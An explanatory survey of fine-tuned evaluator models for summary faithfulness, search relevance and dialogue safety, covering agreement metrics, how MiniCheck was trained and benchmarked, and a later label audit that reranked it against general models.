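# Specialised fine-tuned evaluator models for summarisation, relevance assessment and dialogue safety

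## What a specialised evaluator is and how it is compared with human raters

A summariser can add claims that aren't in its source, a search engine can return irrelevant pages, and a chatbot can give a harmful reply. Developers want to know how often these failures happen. People can judge the output, but this is slow and expensive, so developers use other language models for much of the work.

A specialised evaluator is a model that its developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task, to make one kind of evaluation judgment. The alternative is a general-purpose judge, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines as a large language model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. Users can change a general-purpose judge's criterion by rewriting the prompt. A specialised evaluator is often far smaller and cheaper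 to run, but its criterion is encoded in its weights, so a prompt does little to change it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports tests of specialised evaluators on custom criteria such as harm to a brand. On average, they scored below Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size with a basic prompt.

In summarisation, the evaluator receives a claim, usually one sentence of the summary, and a grounding document, the text on which the claim should be based. It checks the claim for faithfulness, meaning that the document supports everything the claim says. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model of the same name for checking summaries against their sources, gives an example. In a broadcast transcript, one speaker expects airlines to blame both weather and labour problems as beyond their control. A second speaker accepts the excuse about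 weather but rejects the one about labour. The summary sentence says that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. The transcript shows disagreement only about labour, so the correct label is "unsupported".

In search, the item is a query with a document, and a relevance judgment is a label saying how well the document answers the query. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels on a four-grade scale (irrelevant, related, highly relevant, perfectly relevant) and counts only the top two grades as relevant. Suppose someone asks how long a passport renewal takes, and the document lists renewal fees and photo rules. The document is about passport renewal but doesn't answer the question, so it would probably be labelled "related" and counted as not relevant.

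In dialogue safety, the evaluator judges whether a user's message or a model's reply is safe. For example, if a user asks which foods would poison a neighbour's barking dog, and the chatbot declines and suggests a noise complaint, the message is unsafe and the reply is safe. Specialised evaluators for this task are called guard models, and include Llama Guard and WildGuard.

### How a model becomes an evaluator

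Training starts with an existing language model and a set of labelled items. The labels may be ratings or categories given by human raters, called human labels, or they may come from a larger model. The developers give the model being trained each item as one piece of text, such as the source followed by the claim, and train it to return the label.

An evaluator can produce its label in two ways. With a classification output, a small final layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. With a generated verdict, the model still produces words but is trained to answer "true" or "false", and the probability of "true" relative to "false" can serve as a score. Meng and colleagues used both designs for re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results. monoT5 generates the word, and RankLLaMA returns an unbounded score.

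During training, a loss measures how wrong the model is. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one item is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase it most. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. It may adjust all the weights, or keep the original ones fixed and train only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights.

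To turn a score into a verdict, developers set a threshold, above which the output counts as positive. MiniCheck's scores run from 0 to 1, and its default threshold is 0.5. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. If a high score means "probably unsupported", a lower threshold catches more unsupported sentences but also flags more supported ones. Developers who tune the threshold need to do so on labelled items separate from those on which they report results, or the results will look better than they are. Meng and colleagues chose each threshold on one year's test collection and applied it to another's.

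### Scoring the verdicts

In this example, human raters marked 100 of 1,000 summary sentences as unsupported. An evaluator flags 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. With "unsupported" as the positive label, there are 70 true positives (TP), 30 false negatives (FN), 90 false positives (FP) and 810 true negatives (TN). The table also scores a model that never flags anything. The table's last column applies the evaluator's error rates to a test set in which 500 of the 1,000 sentences are unsupported.

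| Measure | Formula | Evaluator | Model that never flags | Evaluator, 500 unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 44% | undefined | 88% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.54 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.60 |

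Accuracy ranks the useless model higher because nine in ten sentences are supported, and a model that approves everything gets those right. The other measures avoid this problem. Recall is the share of unsupported sentences that the evaluator caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative items labelled correctly (here 70% and 90%).

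Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would give. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The observed agreement p_o is 0.88. The evaluator flags 16% of sentences and the human raters flag 10%. If they flagged at random at those rates, both would flag a sentence 1.6% of the time and both would pass it 75.6% of the time, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.772. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.47.

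Krippendorff's alpha is similar but measures disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it is also 0.47 on the 1,000 sentences. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, even when some of them skipped items, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The last column of the table matters when comparing published results. The same evaluator has twice the precision and a higher F1 and kappa there because unsupported sentences are more common. Only recall and balanced accuracy are unchanged. F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. On the original 1,000 sentences, it is 0.54 with "unsupported" as the positive label and 0.93 with "supported".

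Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue on these grounds that balanced accuracy should decide which evaluator to use. Their reasoning starts from what developers usually want, which is to compare how often different systems misbehave. If a system's true rate of unsupported sentences is *x*, the evaluator will report

recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*).

With the evaluator above, a summariser with a true rate of 10% gets a measured rate of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 16%. A worse summariser with a true rate of 20% gets 22%, so the ten-point gap between them shrinks to six. The factor of 0.6 is recall minus the false-positive rate (0.7 − 0.1). It always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so an evaluator with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference between systems.

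In one case from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of items were violations, judge A had a recall of 0.76 and judge B had 0.57, but B raised fewer false alarms. B scored higher on accuracy and F1, while A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. They then simulated 100,000 such choices between judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked systems best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

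The argument is sound for comparing rates but weaker for other uses. An editor who must check every flagged sentence cares about precision. Of the evaluator's 160 flags, 90 are false alarms, which a balanced accuracy of 80% does not show. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the true answer is known. That holds only to the extent that the human labels can be treated as the true answer, which is a fair assumption for some summary sentences but doubtful for many questions of relevance or safety.

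### Single items and whole systems

The comparisons so far have measured item-level agreement, which is agreement on single judgments. System-level agreement is agreement on how whole systems rank. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes the usual system-level procedure for summarisation, which is to average the evaluator's scores for each summariser, average the human ratings in the same way, and correlate the two lists of averages. Researchers studying faithfulness often use classification instead, with human labels for each summary or sentence, as in the example of the 1,000 sentences.

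Two rank correlations are common. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on rank positions, so a single system ranked far out of place affects it heavily. Both range from −1 to 1.

An evaluator can do well on these but badly on single items. In the following invented case, four summarisers each produce 100 sentences. The evaluator flags 60% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 20% of the supported ones.

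| Summariser | Unsupported, by human label | Flagged by the evaluator | Correct flags | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 24 | 6 | 22 |
| B | 20 | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| C | 30 | 32 | 18 | 26 |
| D | 40 | 36 | 24 | 28 |

The evaluator ranks the four summarisers in the same order as the human raters, so tau and rho are both 1. Yet it is wrong on 100 of the 400 sentences, half of its 120 flags are false alarms, and its item-level kappa is only 0.38. The ranking is still correct because the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on every summariser, so they don't change the order of the averages. If D's mistakes were of a kind that the evaluator tends to miss, and it caught only 6 of the 40, D would have 18 flags and move from last place to first, lowering tau to 0 and rho to −0.2.

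Results similar to those in the table occur in practice. Meng and colleagues compared six re-ranker judges and one prompted GPT-4o judge with human assessors over five years of search evaluations. Item-level kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.50, while tau for the ranking of search systems, based on a standard measure of ranking quality, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

However, rankings do not always hold up when item-level agreement is weak. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five general-purpose judges re-decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They had preregistered the prediction that rankings would hold up despite weak item-level agreement, with a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, and the values for individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.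 Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the judge reversed two pairs, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means fifteen.

A high tau is also easy to reach when the test includes some very poor systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) restricted the comparison to pairs of summarisers with similar automatic scores, which are the pairs developers usually need to tell apart. For ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, the correlation with human judgments fell to nearly zero.

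Correlation also ignores a constant shift in scores. A judge that marks every answer slightly too harshly can correlate almost perfectly with the human raters while giving few of the same marks. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 54 general-purpose judges score the accuracy of answers to questions. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

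### Agreement among the human raters

An evaluator's score means little unless the reader knows how much human raters disagree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human rater would not score perfectly against a majority label either, and that the ceiling differs from task to task. In three software-engineering datasets examined in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), agreement among the human raters (alpha) varied widely, from 0.23 for the readability of code to 0.81 for whether a summary of Java code had adequate content.

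Conventional verbal scales, which call a kappa of 0.5 "moderate" and one of 0.9 "almost perfect", can therefore mislead. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions with expert rubrics, the best judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with human experts, roughly the same as the 0.59 between two experts. In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), an automatic evaluator reached 0.84 and 0.85 with two human annotators, who reached 0.92 with each other. The second evaluator has more room to improve despite its higher kappa, because it agrees with the annotators less than they agree with each other.

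For a fair comparison, evaluators and human raters should be scored against the same kind of target. Researchers often score the evaluator against the median or majority label of several raters, then compare the result with the agreement between individual raters. This favours the evaluator, because pooling evens out individual differences and makes the label easier to match. On code readability, Mistral Large, a general-purpose judge, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine raters, which seemed better than the 0.23 among the raters themselves. When He and colleagues scored each rater against the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40, though with 124 code snippets the difference between the judge and the humans was not statistically significant.

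Comparing a judge with human raters only on items where the raters disagree also makes the judge look better relative to them than it is. On code summaries that divided all three raters, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label on content was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the raters was close to zero because the summaries had been selected for their disagreement. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed, the human had a lead of similar size.

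Omar and colleagues use a more direct test. For each item, they draw three human labels, replace one with the model's label, and recompute alpha over the whole set. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if there is good statistical evidence that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 prompted models, 71 of 201 pairings passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. The test needs only the labels, so it would work equally well for a specialised evaluator. It compares the model with a typical member of the whole pool of raters, and Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of them.

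## MiniCheck, a small model that checks summaries against their sources

Researchers trained faithfulness checkers several years before general-purpose judges could check faithfulness from a prompt. Most of the early checkers test for entailment, which means checking whether a statement must be true if a given text is true. FactCC (2020) was trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names and negated sentences. SummaC (2022) splits the source into sentences or paragraphs and uses an entailment model to score the summary sentence against each piece. Its simpler version keeps the highest score. AlignScore (2023) does much the same with chunks of about 350 words, using a model trained on 4.7 million examples of several tasks. QAFactEval (2022) instead picks phrases from the summary, writes a question that each phrase would answer, answers the question from the source, and scores how well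 the two answers match.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built MiniCheck because they thought these checkers handled two common situations badly. The first is a sentence that contains several facts. The sentence about airlines in the previous section contains four facts, and the transcript supports three of them, so the sentence can get a high overall score even though one fact is wrong. The second is a claim whose evidence is spread over several source sentences. For example, a checker has to combine a remark from each of the two speakers to see that they agree about the weather. SummaC can't do this in its default setting because it compares the claim with one source sentence at a time.

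### From claim to document

Training on examples of both situations would help, but real errors with human labels were scarce, and most existing collections were meant only for testing. MiniCheck's developers therefore had GPT-4 write examples. They expected many wrong labels if they asked GPT-4 to judge whole claims against whole documents, so they built each document in a way that largely determined the label in advance.

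Their first method, claim-to-document generation, starts from about 400 human-written sentences from Wikipedia. One of these says that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, which are short statements that can each be checked separately. Here, fact A is that more than 5,000 caravan members were staying at the stadium, and fact B is that the stadium holds 3,000 people.
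2. GPT-4 expands each fact into two sentences that support it only in combination. For B, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says that renovations doubled its capacity. For A, one gives the size of the caravan and the other describes a camp at the stadium.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all four sentences but doesn't state any conclusion from them. The article never mentions the figure of 3,000, so a checker has to work out that twice 1,500 is 3,000.
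4. GPT-4 writes the article again with one of the four sentences left out. Without the renovations, the article gives a capacity of 1,500, and B no longer follows.
5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible smaller claim (here A alone, B alone, and both together), and the developers pair each of these with each article.

The table shows the labels for the full article and three of the shortened ones.

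| Article | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the doubling of capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the original capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the size of the caravan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Every column contains both labels, so a model can't learn to recognise unsupported claims by their wording. It has to check the article for both facts, because the combined claim is unsupported if either fact is. The method also produces many examples from few claims. A claim with two facts has one full article, up to four shortened ones and three versions of the claim, which makes up to 15 labelled items. A claim with four facts could give 135.

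Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support for a claim, since another sentence may contain the same information. The developers had GPT-4 check whether the fact still followed from its remaining sentence and the claim's other facts. They discarded the 53% of shortened articles that still supported the claim.

### From document to claim

Document-to-claim generation starts from real text, because purpose-written articles differ from those a checker will be used on. The developers took about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each and cut each one into three chunks. GPT-4 then summarised each chunk in one sentence of at most 15 words. The developers assumed these sentences were faithful, because language models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short passages. They then split each sentence into atomic facts and merged the facts into smaller claims, as before.

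To create unsupported cases, they deleted one sentence at a time from the chunk and had GPT-4 check each fact in the claim against the remaining text. A claim counted as supported only if all its facts were supported. They also checked each claim against the article's other two chunks, which cover the same topic and sometimes repeat the same facts.

One article was about the Hollywood strikes of 2023. In its summary sentence for the second chunk, GPT-4 wrote that delays had dashed box-office hopes for 2024, at a potential cost of $500 million. That total has to be added up from two estimates in the chunk, a loss of perhaps $400 million from three big films and the $100 million or more that smaller films could have contributed. If either amount is deleted, the total no longer follows from the chunk.

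The labels here depend more on GPT-4's judgment, and some are debatable. In the same example, the first chunk counted as supporting the claim. It estimates losses of $400 million to $600 million but doesn't mention dashed hopes for 2024.

Three of the developers checked 40 items from each method without seeing the labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched that consensus for 80% of claim-to-document items and 78% of document-to-claim items. The individual annotators scored 85% and 88%, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator had helped to form the consensus. Some of the disputed items were hard to judge. In one, the claim was that a woman had lived with and later married a man in Spean Bridge, but the passage mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

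About a fifth of the training labels may therefore be wrong, yet the data was still useful, as the tests below show.

### Training the model

The two methods supplied 7,000 examples each. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment examples, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. ANLI has separate labels for statements that the text contradicts and statements that it neither supports nor contradicts, and the developers relabelled both as "unsupported".

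MiniCheck has three versions, each fine-tuned from an existing model. The best-performing version is based on Flan-T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, and "MiniCheck" below means this version unless stated otherwise. It generates a verdict on whether a document supports a claim, and its score is the probability of the answer "1", which means supported. Given a document about students who meet in a library to study for their final exams, it scored the claim that they are preparing for an examination at 0.98, and the claim that they are on vacation at 0.007.

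The developers trained the model in two stages, first with two passes through the ANLI and claim-to-document examples, then with one pass through the document-to-claim examples. This worked better than mixing all the examples together. The developers suspect that finishing on human-written documents kept the model from adapting too closely to artificial ones.

The researchers also retrained MiniCheck without parts of its training data. With the ANLI examples alone, average balanced accuracy on their benchmark was 59.9%. Adding only the claim-to-document examples raised it to 71.5%, adding only the document-to-claim examples raised it to 72.7%, and adding both raised it to 74.7%. The 14,000 synthetic examples also improved the AlignScore model from 70.4% to 72.7%, although they amounted to less than 0.3% of the data it had already been trained on.

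Simpler ways of generating training data with GPT-4 worked much less well. The developers asked it directly for a document that supported a claim, then for a slightly altered version that didn't. They also had it insert errors into correct summary sentences. Models trained on this data did poorly on held-out examples from the full methods, and one scored worse than chance. This test somewhat favours the full methods, because they produced the test examples. However, a model trained on data from only one of the full methods also beat the older checkers on examples from the other.

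### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

To test MiniCheck, its developers combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, with about 13,000 test items. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label. Nearly all the claims are sentences that models wrote during normal tasks, and the rest come from Wikipedia. The developers left out datasets with deliberately inserted errors, because such errors differ from the ones models make by themselves. They counted claims originally labelled "partially supported" as unsupported.

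The table gives the balanced accuracy (in per cent) of MiniCheck, GPT-4 as tested in 2024, and a later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

| Dataset | Claims | Test items | Unsupported | MiniCheck | GPT-4 | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 69.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 74.3 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
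| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 73.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Council meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 72.2 | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 76% | 74.7 | 79.9 | 77.7 |
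| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | Long answers to general questions | 1,911 | 41% | 85.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Average | | | | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.8 |

Only the first four datasets contain summaries. The overall score is the plain average of the ten results, so one item in WiCE counts about ten times as much as one in ExpertQA. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported items, so catching one more raises the score on that dataset by almost a point. Some of the human labels are also wrong, which the next section covers.

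Earlier studies often tuned a separate threshold for each dataset. *MiniCheck* instead uses the midpoint of each checker's score range, which is 0.5 for most of them, because many users have no labelled data for tuning. When the developers tuned thresholds on validation data, MiniCheck rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%, but AlignScore rose from 70.4% to 72.2% and the more elaborate version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%. Part of the older checkers' deficit therefore came from badly placed thresholds, and someone with a few hundred labelled examples could reduce it by tuning them.

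### Accuracy and cost in 2024

With fixed thresholds, MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 and well above the earlier checkers. The costs below are for the whole test set.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
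| GPT-3.5 | Not published | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| SummaC (simpler version) | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | 66.5% | $1.87 |

On the four summary datasets, MiniCheck and GPT-4 scored about the same, averaging 73.8% and 73.6%. GPT-4's small overall lead came mainly from higher scores on WiCE and FactCheck-GPT.

MiniCheck was more than 400 times cheaper than GPT-4, but the two costs were calculated differently. The GPT-4 figure is what OpenAI charged in early 2024. The MiniCheck figure, 24 cents, covers 18 minutes of running time on the developers' own graphics processor, priced at a rental rate of $0.80 an hour. It excludes the cost of setting up the model and any time the processor sits idle.

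The total can also overstate the cost of checking summaries with GPT-4. MiniCheck's developers normally sent GPT-4 each claim separately, along with the full document. When they had it check all the sentences of a summary at once, the cost on the two TofuEval datasets fell from $16.70 to $6.72, with almost no change in accuracy. The difference in cost between GPT-4 and MiniCheck is still very large for anyone who checks millions of sentences.

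### Splitting claims into facts

Splitting claims into separate facts before checking them brought no consistent benefit, even though MiniCheck was trained on claims that had been split this way. The developers tested the method many fact-checking systems used, which checks each fact separately and accepts a claim only if all its facts pass. They ran the test on nine of the ten datasets, leaving out FactCheck-GPT because it already consists of single facts. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, while QAFactEval's fell by 1.9 and MiniCheck's by 1.4.

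One possible reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 19% of supported claims that contain four facts. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, so the developers advised against it unless it clearly improved accuracy. Splitting may still help when a system has to search for evidence, because the system can search for each fact separately.

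The MiniCheck researchers also tested whether rewriting claims to make sense out of context helps, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the thing. This left GPT-4's average unchanged and lowered MiniCheck's by 0.6 points. They still expect the rewriting to matter for finding the right documents.

### The 7B version and the leaderboard

In August 2024 Bespoke Labs released a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. The model card, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, describes it as a fine-tuned version of InternLM2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters. The training data had the same structure as before, with 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic examples, and the company selected them using unpublished methods. The model accepts documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces), whereas the original reads long documents in chunks of about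 500 words. The licence doesn't allow commercial use without a separate agreement.

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which launched a public ranking for LLM-AggreFact that month, added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, to the benchmark. The 7B model ranked first with an average of 77.4%, but that figure isn't comparable with the original model's 74.7%, because the 7B model's 84.0% on RAGTruth raised its average. The scores for each dataset in *HalluGuard* (2025) give the 7B model an average of 76.8% on the original ten datasets, about two points higher than the original model.

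Little of that gain comes from summaries. Across the four summary datasets, the 7B model averages 74.4%, 0.6 points more than the original, and on AggreFact-CNN it is 4.4 points worse. More than half of the total improvement comes from WiCE, the smallest dataset. For a developer who only needs to check summaries, the larger model's advantage is therefore much smaller than the headline gain.

By November 2026, MiniCheck was no longer near the top of the leaderboard. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the six highest averages as of 15 November, which range from 77.8% to 79.5%. The top five belong to what their makers call decision models. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains that such a model accepts text and a question but returns only numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true. Unlike MiniCheck, it can answer many kinds of question. First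 place went to nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model also from Bespoke Labs.

The top five systems score within one point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a competing checker, calculated a 95% confidence interval about two points wide for their own score, so the order of the top five means little. The test labels are also public, and newer models may have seen them during training.

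### Limits

MiniCheck returns a score but no explanation, so an editor learns that a sentence is probably unsupported but not which part is wrong. Splitting the sentence into facts and scoring each one can locate the error, but with the losses in accuracy and speed described above. Later checkers address this through training. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains on examples that give a few short steps of reasoning before the "yes" or "no", and *InFi-Check* (2026) trains models with about 8 billion parameters to identify the type of error as well. FaithLens, discussed in the next section, also gives explanations.

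The training data is entirely in English. Flan-T5 was trained on other languages before the fine-tuning, but the developers knew of no human-labelled dataset of model errors in another language to test it on.

MiniCheck also assumes that a single document contains all the evidence for a claim. Given several documents, it checks the claim against each one separately and accepts the claim if any of them supports it. If one article said that the Tijuana Stadium used to hold 1,500 people and another said that its capacity had doubled, neither alone would support the figure of 3,000, so MiniCheck would probably reject the claim even though the two articles together prove it. The developers suggest joining the documents into one text, but they didn't need to do so for their benchmark, which contains few if any such cases. The benchmark also doesn't test claims whose evidence is spread across distant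 parts of a long document.

Specialist subjects can also be difficult for the model. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the 7B version on synthetic financial claims and measured an F1 of 67%. Further training on similar claims raised this to 86%. The same training raised F1 only from 53% to 61% on Fin-Fact, a separate set of financial claims, so much of the larger gain probably came from learning the style of the synthetic data.

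## Whether small summary checkers beat large general models

In 2024 MiniCheck, a small model that checks summaries against their sources, scored within a point of GPT-4. That comparison relied on human labels, some of which were wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and found that 117 had the wrong label and another 159 had no clear answer. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the unclear items, three larger general models overtook the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

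### How the audit worked

Eleven of the 14 benchmarks come from LLM-AggreFact, the collection that MiniCheck's developers used for testing. The other three are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables). The researchers removed claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept," and claims that closely copied the document. They then balanced the supported and unsupported items.

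Reviewing one item took a person about four minutes, so they used models to find the labels most likely to be wrong:

1. Four general models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. On 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini then checked the reasoning on these items with three separate prompts. They asked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it matched the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
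3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 items. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

The two readers counted the human label as a mistake if they both found the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable. They attributed the mistake to the model in the 68 cases where both found the reasoning clearly wrong, and classed the remaining 159 items as ambiguous. They initially agreed on only 52% of the items, and rechecked many of their disagreements to rule out slips.

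| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it. |
| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company says an offensive tweet was a joke and meant no offence. The claim says the company apologised. |
| Knowledge | 20% | The claim mentions the Spanish letter ñ, but the document lists only the phonetic symbol for that sound. |
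| Numerical | 10% | The document says 1000.3 and the claim says 1000. |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these types.

Three of the four summary datasets were among the worst affected. Across all four, the number of sentences labelled unsupported fell from 197 to 134, and 45 sentences turned out to be ambiguous. In AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21.

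The audit is biased towards general models. The researchers reviewed an item only if one of the four general models disagreed with its label, so they never reviewed a wrong label that all four accepted, even if MiniCheck had judged the item correctly. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of their ranking for this reason, but o1, which they did rank, comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgments. They also warn against applying the combined 16% rate of bad items to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced their sample.

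### The ranking after correction

Seo and colleagues call the corrected set ClearFacts and the ambiguous set GrayFacts. They scored models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "supported" and "unsupported" labels. The table shows the top six of the nine models they ranked, with ranks in brackets. The general models received instructions but no examples.

| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
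|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |

MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth overstates its decline, since only 1.7 points separate third place from sixth. Its drop relative to o1 matters more. MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead with the original labels to 4.2 points behind with the corrected ones.

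The scores on GrayFacts are far below the 50 or so that random guessing would give. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. The selection method probably contributes too, because an item could enter GrayFacts only if a general model had contradicted its label. MiniCheck wasn't used in the selection, so its higher score on GrayFacts doesn't show that it handles ambiguity better.

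### General models with worked examples

Earlier comparisons, including the one in 2024, gave general models only instructions (zero-shot prompting). Seo and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, adding nine worked examples with written reasoning to the prompt. The examples covered three supported claims, three unsupported claims and three that contradicted the document.

The examples helped 11 of the 12 general models. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 on ClearFacts, and o1 reached 88.7, the highest score of any model. The choice of examples made little difference, as GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

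Some of the gain may come from differences in the prompts' instructions rather than from the examples. The zero-shot prompt lets a model accept a claim that the document strongly implies, while the few-shot prompt requires it to reject a claim if any of the information is missing.

The benefit of few-shot prompting is especially clear on summaries. On the corrected labels of the four summary datasets, MiniCheck averages 79.9, about the same as GPT-4o (79.4) and o1 (80.2) when they are given no examples. With examples, GPT-4o averages 85.7 and o1 averages 87.8. These averages are based on only 350 sentences, and GPT-4o has an advantage because it helped select the labels for review. Even so, comparisons without few-shot prompting clearly underrate general models.

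### Claims that need several steps

MiniCheck's largest deficit was on claims that need several steps of reasoning. It scored 59.3 on CoverBench and 74.9 on Hover, while o1 with examples scored 75.1 and 85.3. The gap was much smaller on the LLM-AggreFact items, where MiniCheck scored 82.0 and o1 scored 85.4.

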